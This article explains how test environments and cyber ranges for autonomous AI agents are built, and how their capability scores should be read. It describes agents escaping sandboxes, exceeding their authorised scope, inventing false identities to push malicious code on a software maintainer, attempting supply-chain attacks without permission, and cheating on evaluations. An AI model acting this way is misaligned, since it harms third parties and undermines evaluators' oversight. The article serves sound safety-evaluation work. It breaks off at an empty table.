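# Realism and containment in test environments for autonomous AI agents

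## Cyber ranges, testbeds and the conflict between realism and containment

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal using tools such as a command line or a web browser. It issues a command, reads the output and chooses its next command, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. To learn what an agent can do, or what it will do without human direction, evaluators put it in a test environment, which is a set of machines, networks, data and software assembled for the test. Test environments range from one server with a planted weakness to reproductions of a company's office network or a water plant's controls.

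Designers of test environments have to balance fidelity and containment. Fidelity, or realism, is how closely a test environment reproduces the features of reality that matter to the question asked. Containment means keeping the effects of a test inside that environment. Security researchers have faced this problem for as long as they have experimented with live malware. It became pressing for AI agents in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real systems or people outside the test environment.

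Evaluators build copies because testing can disrupt working systems. *A Survey of Industrial Control System Testbeds* (Holm, Karresand and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment in which an ordinary vulnerability scanner crashed 18% of the programmable logic controllers tested. These controllers are the small, rugged computers that operate pumps, valves and switches. The survey also notes that on Swedish railways, a gap of more than 15 seconds in the data from a trackside computer is enough to block every train due on that stretch. An untried AI agent adds further uncertainty. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out, developers test a model before release because they do not yet know what it can do.

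### The parts of a test environment

Much of a test environment is what any organisation's computer system would contain. Its machines are usually virtual, meaning that software on a larger host imitates a complete computer. The network's layout determines which machines can reach which others. The data consists of files, passwords, setup instructions and half-forgotten documents that an intruder might read for clues.

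The evaluators add a task and a scorer to these. A common format is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security exercise in which the player has to find a hidden piece of data, the flag. In Anthropic's version, the model receives a fictional scenario, is told that a flag is on another machine in the network, and has to break in and retrieve it by any method. Grading is easy because the scorer only compares the agent's answer with the correct string, but the result is all or nothing, as Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI observed in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). AISI therefore also divides tasks into checkpoints and reads the logs, partly with automatic graders, to see how far a failed attempt got.

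The remaining part is the sandbox, the isolated computing space in which the agent's commands run. AISI uses virtual machines to separate its agents from its other systems, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026. The sandbox differs from the scope of a test, which is a rule defining the systems and actions that the evaluators have authorised. If the sandbox has an opening, an agent can go outside the scope without attacking the sandbox.

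Assembling all this by hand for every new test is slow and makes the results hard for other teams to reproduce. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, an open-source software package, reduces the setup to two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for its infrastructure. It also encourages evaluators to verify that each task can be solved, because otherwise a score of zero could mean either that the agent is incapable or that the task is broken.

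### From network testbeds to ranges for AI agents

A testbed is a laboratory installation for repeatable experiments. The University of Utah has run Emulab, one of the early shared testbeds, since April 2000, and dozens of other sites have replicated it. A researcher describes a network in a script, and the Emulab software reserves real computers from a pool and configures the switches between them to form that network.

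The DETER testbed, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), used the Emulab software to study security problems such as denial-of-service attacks and the spread of worms. Its designers wanted researchers elsewhere to run experiments remotely while the attacks stayed inside the testbed, but these aims conflicted early on. Most of the first malware experiments used imitation worms that copied how real worms spread without infecting anything. When an experiment used real malware, the operators had to disconnect the testbed from the internet and help run the experiment.

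Some people around DETER thought this was too strict. In *A two-constraint approach to risky cybersecurity experiment management*, Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues (2008) wrote that heavy containment "unnecessarily stifles research". They proposed that the experimenter, who knows what the experiment needs, would state limits that leave its purpose intact, and the testbed's operators would add their own. They saw this separation as an advantage because neither party has to understand everything the other knows. DETERLab, the public service built on the testbed, likewise customises containment for each experiment.

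Military ranges developed alongside these academic testbeds. A cyber range is a test environment that reproduces a network of several machines for attack and defence exercises. According to *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (Cashman, Milner and colleagues, 2025), the first ones in the United States came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's best-known range is the National Cyber Range. AFCEA, an association for military communications, traces it to a national cybersecurity initiative that the Bush administration signed in 2008. Two academic groups, the DETER team and the University of Utah, worked together on an $8.6 million contract to build parts of the range, according to an ISI announcement. In October 2012, after seven large experiments, DARPA handed the range to the Defense Department's Test Resource Management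 Center, as *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012) reported. The center's *National Cyber Range* page describes network isolation good enough to run four independent tests at once, each at a different level of secrecy.

Present-day ranges are large. Cashman and colleagues describe Cyber Yankee, a two-week National Guard exercise with more than 300 participants and about 1,500 virtual machines. Each of four teams defends roughly 200 machines. About a dozen of these are servers, network devices and imitation industrial equipment. The rest are office workstations on which software imitates employees at work, so that the attackers can hide their traffic among ordinary activity. Every third year the organisers extend the network to a real water treatment facility at a training site in Indiana.

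Government laboratories built testbeds for industrial control systems (ICS), the computers, controllers and sensors that run a physical process. The US Department of Energy's national testbed programme includes real power grid components. Sandia National Laboratories built an environment that connects real devices to simulated networks and a simulated power system.

Evaluators of AI models adopted ranges late, after first using question sets and CTFs. In 2023, when AISI was designing its first cyber tests, many evaluations still consisted of questions with graded answers. AISI used CTFs from the start, commissioning its own and adapting public ones. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF challenges. By then, Ghanem was already explaining why AISI was moving on from CTFs. The typical CTF runs only on Linux, while real offices have many Windows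 machines. Its network is flat, so every machine is visible to every other and a quick scan reveals the whole layout. It contains few false trails and hardly ever has a defender watching for intruders. Much of a real intrusion is tedious searching, which organisers leave out because human players would find it dull, but this may be where an AI agent's abilities differ most from a person's.

AISI found that existing ranges did not meet its needs. Many are designed to train people and tend to offer a narrow set of actions around a single weakness. Ghanem suggested that the engineers who could build better ones are mostly busy defending real networks. So AISI built its own ranges, which run many virtual machines on powerful dedicated servers and include working defensive software and firewalls between parts of the network. Evaluators can use them to test whether an agent can find its way through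 an organisation's network, which they cannot learn by having it find a hidden string on one server.

### A pump controller, simulated, emulated and real

Builders can reproduce any part of a real system in several ways. One such part is a waterworks controller that starts a pump when the water in a tank drops below two metres and stops it at three.

A simulation replaces the system with a model that computes its behaviour. The controller becomes a few lines of code that start the pump at two metres and stop it at three, and the tank becomes an equation in which the level changes each second by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area. If the pump delivers 0.05 cubic metres a second, the town draws 0.03 and the tank covers 20 square metres, the level rises by a millimetre a second and the pump runs for about 17 minutes. An agent that switches the pump off will see the level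 fall at a believable rate, but it cannot find programming errors in the manufacturer's software, because the simulation doesn't include that software.

Emulation means running real software on substitute hardware or networks. Here the manufacturer's own program runs on an ordinary computer that imitates the controller's processor. The program's errors come along with it, so an agent could discover one. Timing may differ, and so may anything that depends on the physical circuitry. (Some writers, Holm and colleagues among them, reserve "emulation" for imitating a processor instruction by instruction and call the faster alternative, which lets software use the host's processor more directly, virtualisation.)

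Using real equipment means putting the controller on a bench and wiring it to a pump and tank, or more cheaply to a computer that simulates them. This gives the highest fidelity for the device but costs the most, and an attack may damage the controller.

Which version is good enough depends on what evaluators want to test. The simulation may be enough to show whether an agent understands that stopping the pump will empty the tank. Holm and colleagues hold that simulation is insufficient for testing whether an agent can find an unknown flaw in the controller, because the simulated code would differ from the real code. *Pains, Gains and PLCs*, an account of building a control system testbed at Lancaster University, similarly warns that simplified assumptions about the hardware can leave out states that the real device can enter.

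### Four requirements

*On the Use of Emulab Testbeds for Scientifically Rigorous Experiments* (Siaterlis, Garcia and Genge, 2013) examines what a testbed needs to support proper science. Holm and colleagues list its requirements as fidelity, repeatability, measurement accuracy and safe execution, though the 2013 abstract gives the fourth as "interference". The paper is about network experiments, but all four requirements also apply to AI agents, with some changes.

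Fidelity requires a testbed to reproduce the real system as accurately as possible. In practice a partial copy is often enough, as the pump example shows, but the builder has to know which parts matter. Of the 30 control system testbeds surveyed by Holm and colleagues, 19 were described without any discussion of fidelity, which makes their results hard to interpret.

A test is repeatable if running it again produces the same results, or statistically consistent ones. Tests of agents can realistically meet only the weaker standard, because the same model can take a different path each time it is given the same task. AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations for AI developers, reported incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.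 At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 independent runs would have about a 90% chance of containing no incidents. Evaluators must also restore the same starting state before each run, but they cannot reset the internet. During AISI's tests, one agent left public messages online that later agents found and used, so those runs were no longer independent of each other.

Measurement accuracy means that observing a test should not alter its outcome. An evaluator needs to record the agent's commands and network traffic without slowing the machines or giving the agent information it would lack in a real network. This recording is separate from the defensive monitoring that Ghanem wants inside a range. A simulated company's intrusion alarm is part of what the agent faces, and the agent should be able to trip or avoid it.

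Safe execution means isolating the activity within the testbed, since nobody can be sure beforehand what an attack will do. DETERLab warns that malware in an experiment may interfere with other experiments on the same machines, overwhelm the testbed's control servers or escape to the outside world. It also warns that malware from outside may infect the experimental machines and involve the testbed in someone else's attack without its operators' knowledge.

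Safety depends more on containment when AI agents are being tested than in ordinary use of the same models. Developers normally release models with cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran the tests behind the 2026 disclosures without these classifiers, because blocking such activity would have prevented the tests from measuring the models' maximum capability. Anthropic says this practice "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

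### Where realism and containment conflict, and where they do not

Realism and containment can conflict over something as routine as downloading a software package. Suppose an agent has gained control of one machine in a cyber range and needs a tool that the machine lacks. A human attacker would download it within seconds from a public package registry, an online library of free software. If the evaluators have blocked all outbound access, meaning every network path from the agent to systems outside the test environment, the agent has to write the tool itself or do without. It may then fail for a reason that no real attacker would face, and its score will understate the danger.

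There are good reasons to connect a cyber range to the internet. AISI granted internet access so that its agents could download tools, and Irregular argues that scenarios "lose fidelity" without controlled access, because real attackers rely on the internet. But downloading a package requires sending a request out, and a general connection that allows this also allows login attempts, uploads and emails to strangers. An agent that needs a single file therefore gets a way to reach anyone online.

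Evaluators can reduce the risk by permitting only package installation, through an intermediary server that passes requests to the registry and stores copies of the responses. Safety then depends on that server having no flaw that the agent can exploit. OpenAI (2026) used this arrangement, and its models found a previously unknown flaw in the server.

A test environment can be made more realistic in many ways without becoming less safe. Most of what Ghanem found missing from CTFs needs no outside connection: Windows machines, a divided network, false trails, defensive monitoring, and a suspicious document in one office that reveals something about another. The imitation employees at Cyber Yankee generate their traffic inside the exercise network. Virtual machines help with both realism and containment, because they run real software, including its unpatched flaws, while isolating it from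 the rest of the host. A team that finds its range unconvincing can therefore improve it considerably before considering an outside connection.

A believable company name or login page is harmless in a sealed range, but if there is a path to the outside, such details make it harder for an agent to tell where the exercise ends. A fictional company name that Irregular chose matched a real internet domain, and in a small share of runs, models mistook the real domain for part of the challenge and attacked it. Anthropic notes that a target's realistic appearance is not clear evidence that it is real, because evaluators add realistic details on purpose.

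### Escape, open access and granted access

News reports of an AI "escaping" a test can refer to different events. The useful way to tell them apart is by the state of the containment barrier before the agent acted.

In a sandbox escape, the agent defeats a working isolation barrier, as in the OpenAI case of July 2026. The evaluators wrongly assumed that the barrier would withstand the agent, and the agent's success is evidence of its capability.

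No such feat is needed when access is left open by mistake and the evaluators believe the test environment is sealed. Anthropic disclosed cases of this kind later the same month. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. Checking the connections before the run could have revealed the mistake.

Evaluators who grant access on purpose know the path exists and have accepted the risk. Failures occur when the agent uses that access in ways they did not expect. AISI states that its incident was not a sandbox escape, because it had deliberately permitted internet access. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, the intended scope was only the simulated range, but nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could and could not do with the open internet.

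These cases are not perfectly distinct. OpenAI's models escaped through a server that the evaluators had installed to allow limited access, so the weak point in the barrier was a path opened on purpose. The labels are also a poor guide to how bad an incident was. AISI's agents defeated no barrier, yet one invented false identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

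## Deciding what the result must predict

Evaluators test an agent to predict what it could do outside the test, and the test environment they need depends on the prediction. An environment suited to testing whether an agent can break into one program may be useless for testing whether it could take over a company. AI cyber evaluations have often been built without deciding what their results must predict. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) call such evaluations ad hoc in the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, and fault them for lacking a systematic account of the phases of an attack.

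### Validation for an intended use

In modelling and simulation, the engineering field behind flight simulators and war games, practitioners distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that the model matches its specification. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for a particular intended use. Validating a test environment for one use therefore doesn't validate it for every use. The simulated pump controller, for instance, is valid for some questions about an agent and invalid for others.

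AISI's shorter cyber tests show that a result can suit one use and not another. AISI keeps a suite of self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. From a model's success rates it calculates a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take experts 16 minutes. AISI limits each model's work on a task to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this limit understates what the models can do but keeps results comparable over time. The results are therefore suitable for tracking progress, but not for finding the hardest task that a model can manage. In February 2026, AISI used them to estimate that the horizon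 had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

Designers of training simulators also distinguish between physical fidelity, which is how closely a copy looks and feels like the original, and functional fidelity, which is how closely its responses to the user match the original's. A mock cockpit with authentic seats and dials but crude handling has high physical and low functional fidelity, while a desktop computer running an accurate flight model has the reverse. Functional fidelity usually matters more for an agent at a command line, because the agent perceives little besides the text that comes back. An imitation server can run on any hardware as long as it answers each command as the original would, including the errors and delays. Physical fidelity matters when the hardware changes the answer, as it can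 with an industrial controller.

### Four claims about an agent

Evaluators mostly draw one of four conclusions about a dangerous agent: that it can do one step of an attack, that it can complete a whole attack, that it would succeed against a defended organisation, or that it would choose to attack unprompted.

To show that an agent can do a single step, such as finding a weakness in a web application, evaluators need the real software and the tools an attacker would have, but not the rest of the company. CTF tasks suit this purpose well. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The origin of the weakness also matters. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* uses an easy test, in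 which the model looks for planted flaws in a small part of a program, and a difficult one, in which it looks for unknown flaws in a large part. Only the difficult test helps show whether an agent could find something that the software's owners have missed.

A whole attack requires the agent to carry what it learns on one machine over to the next. The network's internal divisions, passwords and dead ends therefore have to work as they would in a real company, and the agent needs enough time to get lost and recover. Evaluators can leave out the defenders if they restrict the claim to undefended networks.

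Good results on single steps do not guarantee a good result on the whole. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each step of a 32-step attack would finish about 19% of the time. In practice, an agent can retry a step or go around it, but combining steps is a separate skill. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that handle code generation or network analysis well but fail to put such tasks in order or to repair their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate operational risk. The failures it lists suggest that these tests overestimate it, since an agent that passes every step test but cannot combine the steps is less dangerous than its scores imply.

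In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 single-step challenges but averaged 59% on multi-step scenarios. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because Irregular counted a single-step challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once.

Hints can turn a test of a whole attack into a test of one step. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, using 15 real web applications and eight company-like networks containing 156 machines. At the hardest level, the agent received only a starting address. At the easier levels, the researchers told it which web pages had flaws and of what type, or gave it the network's layout and a list of known weaknesses. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex, found and exploited 16.1% of the web flaws without hints and 33.0% with them. On the networks, its success rate rose from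 31.7% to 46.3%. So about half of its success on the web tasks with hints depended on the researchers having already done the searching.

The attacker's starting position matters for the same reason. Ghanem said AISI's ranges assume the attacker already has initial access, so they cover an attack only from that point onward. Booz Allen tested models both with and without initial access. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos, given a stolen employee password, took administrator control on every attempt. It also took over the network when it started outside with no password, which no other model did.

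Before claiming that an agent would succeed against a defended organisation, evaluators have to test it against the defences that could stop it there. That means up-to-date software, monitoring, and people or programs that respond to an alarm by cutting off a machine or cancelling a password. An alarm must also hinder the agent, or the agent has no reason to avoid setting it off. The company and its business records can be invented. Liu and colleagues put decoy machines and antivirus software in some of their networks, and the agents touched the decoys and left warning signs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports its own experiments and recommends that evaluators go beyond passive, vulnerable systems and include active defenders.

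Many of these priorities reverse when the claim is about what an agent would choose to do. In a capability test the evaluators order the agent to attack, so an attack is mostly evidence of obedience. To learn what it would do unprompted, they have to give it an ordinary assignment, the permissions and instructions it would have in real use, and an opportunity to do something harmful that would help it finish. The surroundings must be believable, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently, but the attack does not need to be technically possible. A fake software registry is enough if the agent believes it is real, since the evaluators want to know whether the agent attempts the attack.

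AISI has run simulations of this sort and reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people's systems rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the model created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission but went ahead without receiving it.

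Capability tests sometimes produce evidence about agents' choices by accident. In the incident that AISI disclosed in August 2026, the prompt had named the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond those limits, two of them involving its GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these agents had been told to hack, their behaviour shows that agents may cross stated limits during an attack, but it is weak evidence that they would start one while sorting somebody's email. Breaking the rules can also undermine the capability result. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and an agent that reaches the flag by a shortcut has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure.

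### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's two best-known ranges test the claim that an agent can complete a whole attack. AISI credits SpecterOps, an American security company, with designing and building them. SpecterOps bases its scenarios on attacks its staff have carried out for clients, and each scenario has "known completion paths", according to SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*.

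"The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network, which the agent can access from the start. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the attack crosses four subnets, or separate sections of the network, and that the designers made the range vulnerable on purpose. "Cooling Tower" is an attack on an industrial control system, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* lists it as having seven steps. Like "The Last Ones", it includes ordinary IT systems, which the agent has to get past.

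Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A month later AISI published results for a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In July AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, according to NIST, the US standards agency. By then the strongest American models were averaging 28.5 of the 32 steps.

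| Model | The Last Ones: attempts completed | The Last Ones: average steps | Cooling Tower: attempts completed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | – | AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 | none | AISI, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – | AISI, May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |
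| GLM-5.2 | – | 11 | – | NIST, July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | – | NIST, July 2026 |

The average number of steps completed helps show how far unfinished runs got, which the completion rate does not. Mythos Preview's overall average of 22 includes three runs that completed all 32 steps, so its seven unfinished runs in April must have averaged about 18. But the average counts all steps equally, and an agent that has completed 22 of 32 steps has not necessarily done two thirds of the work.

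An agent that fails an early step in a chain may também never reach the later ones, so the test doesn't measure how well it would do on them. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, and AISI noted that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Evaluators who mainly want to know about the equipment could start the agent beyond the office network, but they could then no longer claim to have tested a whole attack.

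All these scores depend on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. Extra tokens used to matter little because most models soon got stuck. But in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onward could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks in that study went unsolved with 10 million tokens but were solved within 50 million.

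The success rate rose roughly logarithmically with the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points, and the next 5.4 would require another 50 million tokens. This is expensive for evaluators, who have to run many tasks many times, but it may not be for an attacker with a single target, since an average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI around $10.

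AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. AISI's test ranges had no active defenders and little defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI still listed these gaps in July 2026 and would not say whether its results applied to well-defended systems.

### Which way an omission pushes the score

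For each feature that a test environment lacks, evaluators can ask whether its absence made the agent's task easier or harder than it would be in reality. They might ask this, for example, when estimating how often an attacker using the agent would succeed against an ordinary company.

The absence of defenders usually inflates the score, because an agent can scan every machine in the building and try passwords for hours without being disconnected. Granting initial access also inflates it, because the agent skips a stage at which real attacks often fail. An incomplete reset between runs has the same effect. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target.

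Missing tools, small budgets and a weak scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory) all lower the score. Booz Allen found that this effect could be large. When it ranked 18 models as attackers, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for Claude Mythos. Booz Allen then paired Sonnet 5 with inexpensive attack software, and the result contradicted the ranking.

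Planted solutions can make an agent's score too high or too low. They inflate it because the designers guarantee that a route exists, whereas an intruder in a real network may spend a week on a system that has no usable flaw. They deflate it when only the planted route earns credit. Liu and colleagues found that their agents discovered genuine flaws that were not on the benchmark's list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. Real networks also accumulate forgotten machines and old accounts, so a test range with one intended path may offer an agent fewer ways in than a typical office network.

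Evaluators can set goals on real software and hardware without planting flaws or prescribing a path, as Irregular does in its FrontierCyber suite. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the suite's easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none of those rated elite. But failures are harder to interpret without a planted flaw, because a challenge that no model solves may be impossible.

A test can also mislead when it is too easy for the models taking it, because their scores bunch up near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* argues that this happened in comparisons between GPT-5.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos was much better at developing working attacks, but many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, so the scores barely reflected the difference.

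### When the errors point in opposite directions

A test score is an upper bound on the agent's real-world performance if every omission makes the test easier than reality, and a lower bound if every omission makes it harder. The Last Ones lacks defenders, which makes it easier, but it also limits the agent's tokens, which makes it harder, so its score can't be read as either bound.

A completion rate of 30% in a test environment is consistent with very different rates against a real company. If a larger budget would double the rate to 60% but defenders would stop two out of three otherwise successful attacks, the real rate would be 20%. If a larger budget and better tools would raise it to 80% and short-staffed defenders would stop only one attack in ten, the real rate would be 72%. Evaluators cannot tell which case applies without measuring these effects separately, and they cannot assume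 that the effects cancel out, because nothing makes them equal in size. Chance makes even the rate in the test environment uncertain, since 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Individual outcomes are easier to interpret than rates. After a success, evaluators need to consider only the omissions that made the task easier, and after a failure, only those that made it harder. They can then narrow the claim until those omissions no longer matter. NIST concluded from Kimi K3's single completed run that the model can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks on its own. The missing defenders do not weaken that conclusion, because it covers only networks with almost no defenders. Nor does the token limit, since more tokens would only have made success more likely.

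AISI has tried to remove some of the omissions. In December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented AISI's hardest range so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The company has separate Windows networks for its offices, administrators and researchers, and automated protection on its machines (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The agent starts without a password for any of these networks and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost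 $168.

Some features of the Zero Energy test still made the agents' task easier than a real attack, while others may have limited their results. Nobody responded to alarms during those 15 hours. The designers had expected the agent to break into outward-facing machines before it could reach the protected ones, but a misconfigured router let it skip that stage. They had also switched off a set of Windows protections that worked badly inside nested virtual machines, so the technology used to isolate the range made it less realistic. However, AISI believes that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. The range is also small, with no real users, no old clutter and none of the cloud services on which most organisations now depend. The effect of these differences is hard to guess, because fewer machines mean fewer distractions for an intruder but also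 fewer forgotten weaknesses.

Even a perfect score in Zero Energy therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often GPT-6.2 Astra would defeat a real company's security. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a range with the same gaps. Better software for the weaker model could still change that comparison, as it changed Booz Allen's ranking.

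## Choosing between real equipment, emulation and simulation

Once evaluators know what a test must predict, they have to decide which parts of the system to reproduce with real equipment and which to imitate. This is fairly easy for an office network, which is mostly software that a virtual machine can run unchanged. It is harder for a waterworks, which also has pumps, pipes and water. Researchers who built testbeds for industrial control systems therefore argued about which parts should be real long before anyone tested an AI agent.

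Sources disagree on what counts as a testbed. Idaho National Laboratory's *INL Cyber Security Research* defines one as a functioning model at or near full scale. Ani and Watson (2021), in *What Makes an Industrial Control System Security Testbed Credible and Acceptable*, observe that people in the field often use the word for a simulation. Knowing that an agent attacked a "power grid testbed" is therefore not enough to tell whether any of the equipment was real.

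### The layers of a control system

The bottom layer of a control system is the physical process, such as water flowing into a tank. Sensors measure the process, and actuators, such as pumps and valves, change it. Controllers read the sensors and command the actuators. A network links the controllers to a control room, where servers store the history of the process and operators watch it on screens. An intruder who enters through an office computer starts near the top layer, far from the physical process where any physical damage happens.

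Builders can choose between real equipment, emulation and simulation separately for each layer. Operator screens usually run on Windows or Linux, so a virtual machine can reproduce them with almost no loss of realism. The network can use real industrial switches or virtual ones. A sensor can be a real probe, which drifts and gets dirty, or a program that sends out a number at intervals. Controllers are harder to copy, because many rely on proprietary hardware and software that ordinary virtualisation tools do not support. Holm and colleagues add that such devices can stay in service for up to 40 years, so a test environment may need to include old models. They knew of only one project, at Idaho National Laboratory, that was trying to emulate existing field devices, and they expected the devices' many undocumented functions to make this difficult.

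Their survey counted how the builders of 30 testbeds had handled each layer. Some testbeds used more than one method for the same layer.

| Layer | Testbeds describing it | Simulation | Emulation | Virtualisation | Real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control centre | 20 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Network | 22 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Controllers and other field devices | 23 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Physical process | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

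None of the 30 builders described using a real physical process, and 18 did not explain how they had reproduced one. Few had virtualised their control centres, although Holm and colleagues thought most could have done so. Their survey recommends virtualisation or emulation over simulation and hardware, because these methods keep the real software and are easy to copy and rearrange. Where neither works, as with many older controllers, they consider simulation good enough for most purposes other than finding unknown flaws.

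### A real controller in a simulated plant

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is a common compromise in which real control equipment runs a simulated process. For the pump controller described earlier, a computer calculates the water level and sends it to the controller as if a sensor had measured it. The controller runs the manufacturer's software, decides whether to start the pump, and sends its command along the wire that would normally lead to the pump. The computer receives the command, calculates how the pump would change the level over the next fraction of a second, and sends back the new value. An agent attacking this controller faces its real flaws and responses, but no water can spill.

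The loop has to run in real time because a real controller runs on its own clock. If the computer takes longer to calculate a step than the step is supposed to last, the controller receives outdated readings and may do things it would never do in the plant. A purely simulated plant can compute a day of operation in a minute, or pause while a difficult calculation finishes, because its clock is simulated too.

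### Three installations compared

NIST built its testbed to measure how security protections affect industrial processes and how those processes perform under attack. Candell, Zimmerman and Stouffer (2015) explain in *An Industrial Control System Cybersecurity Performance Testbed* that the aim was to come as close as possible to real industrial systems without building an entire plant. One part of the testbed simulates a chemical factory using the Tennessee Eastman model, a set of equations for a reaction that turns four ingredients into two products. The process needs constant control to stay stable, so interfering with the controls can destabilize it.

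NIST connected this model to a real programmable logic controller, industrial switches, a firewall and an operator screen. Each simulated sensor appears on the network as a separate device. But the controller does less than it would in a factory. It passes readings from the plant model to a second program, which makes the control decisions, and then passes the commands back. An agent could find a genuine flaw in the controller's software, but the logic that keeps the reactor stable is in the second program.

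The testbed also has a robotic section, where two small industrial robots move ball-shaped parts between imitation machining stations. Because the robots are real, NIST had to protect people from them. A separate safety controller monitors a light curtain, which detects anyone reaching in at the front of the table, and an emergency stop button. If either is triggered, a relay loses power and the robots halt. In a test of an AI agent, containment would have to cover this safety equipment as well as the network, since the protection works only if the agent cannot disable it.

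iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes a testbed in Singapore that runs a real process. The small plant, commissioned in March 2015, purifies about 19 litres of water a minute, roughly a hundredth of what the town in the pump example draws. The water passes through storage, chemical treatment, fine filters, ultraviolet lamps and reverse osmosis, and a sixth stage uses the rejected water to clean the filters. The controllers, network and operator screens are real products, and researchers can read and replace the control programs. The plant recycles its water or sends it to a neighbouring testbed. iTrust gives water scarcity as the reason, but this also means an experiment cannot contaminate anyone's drinking water.

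Even a real plant can be poorly suited to some experiments. Mathur and Tippenhauer report in *SWaT* (2016) that the testbed's design sometimes made it difficult to detect attacks or to derive a mathematical model of the plant from its measurements.

The Cyber Yankee exercise can combine simulated and real equipment. In most years, its industrial equipment is simulated by software that responds over Modbus, a common industrial protocol. This software can accept a command to open a valve, but no water moves. The military platform that hosts the exercise can also connect to a training site in Indiana, which Cashman and colleagues describe as "a derelict city with utilities". Participants can then act on the site's infrastructure in person or over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile phone service. Each of these links makes the exercise more like a real attack but adds a path that the organisers have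 to control.

| Installation | Real | Imitated | Published scale | Suited to showing | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
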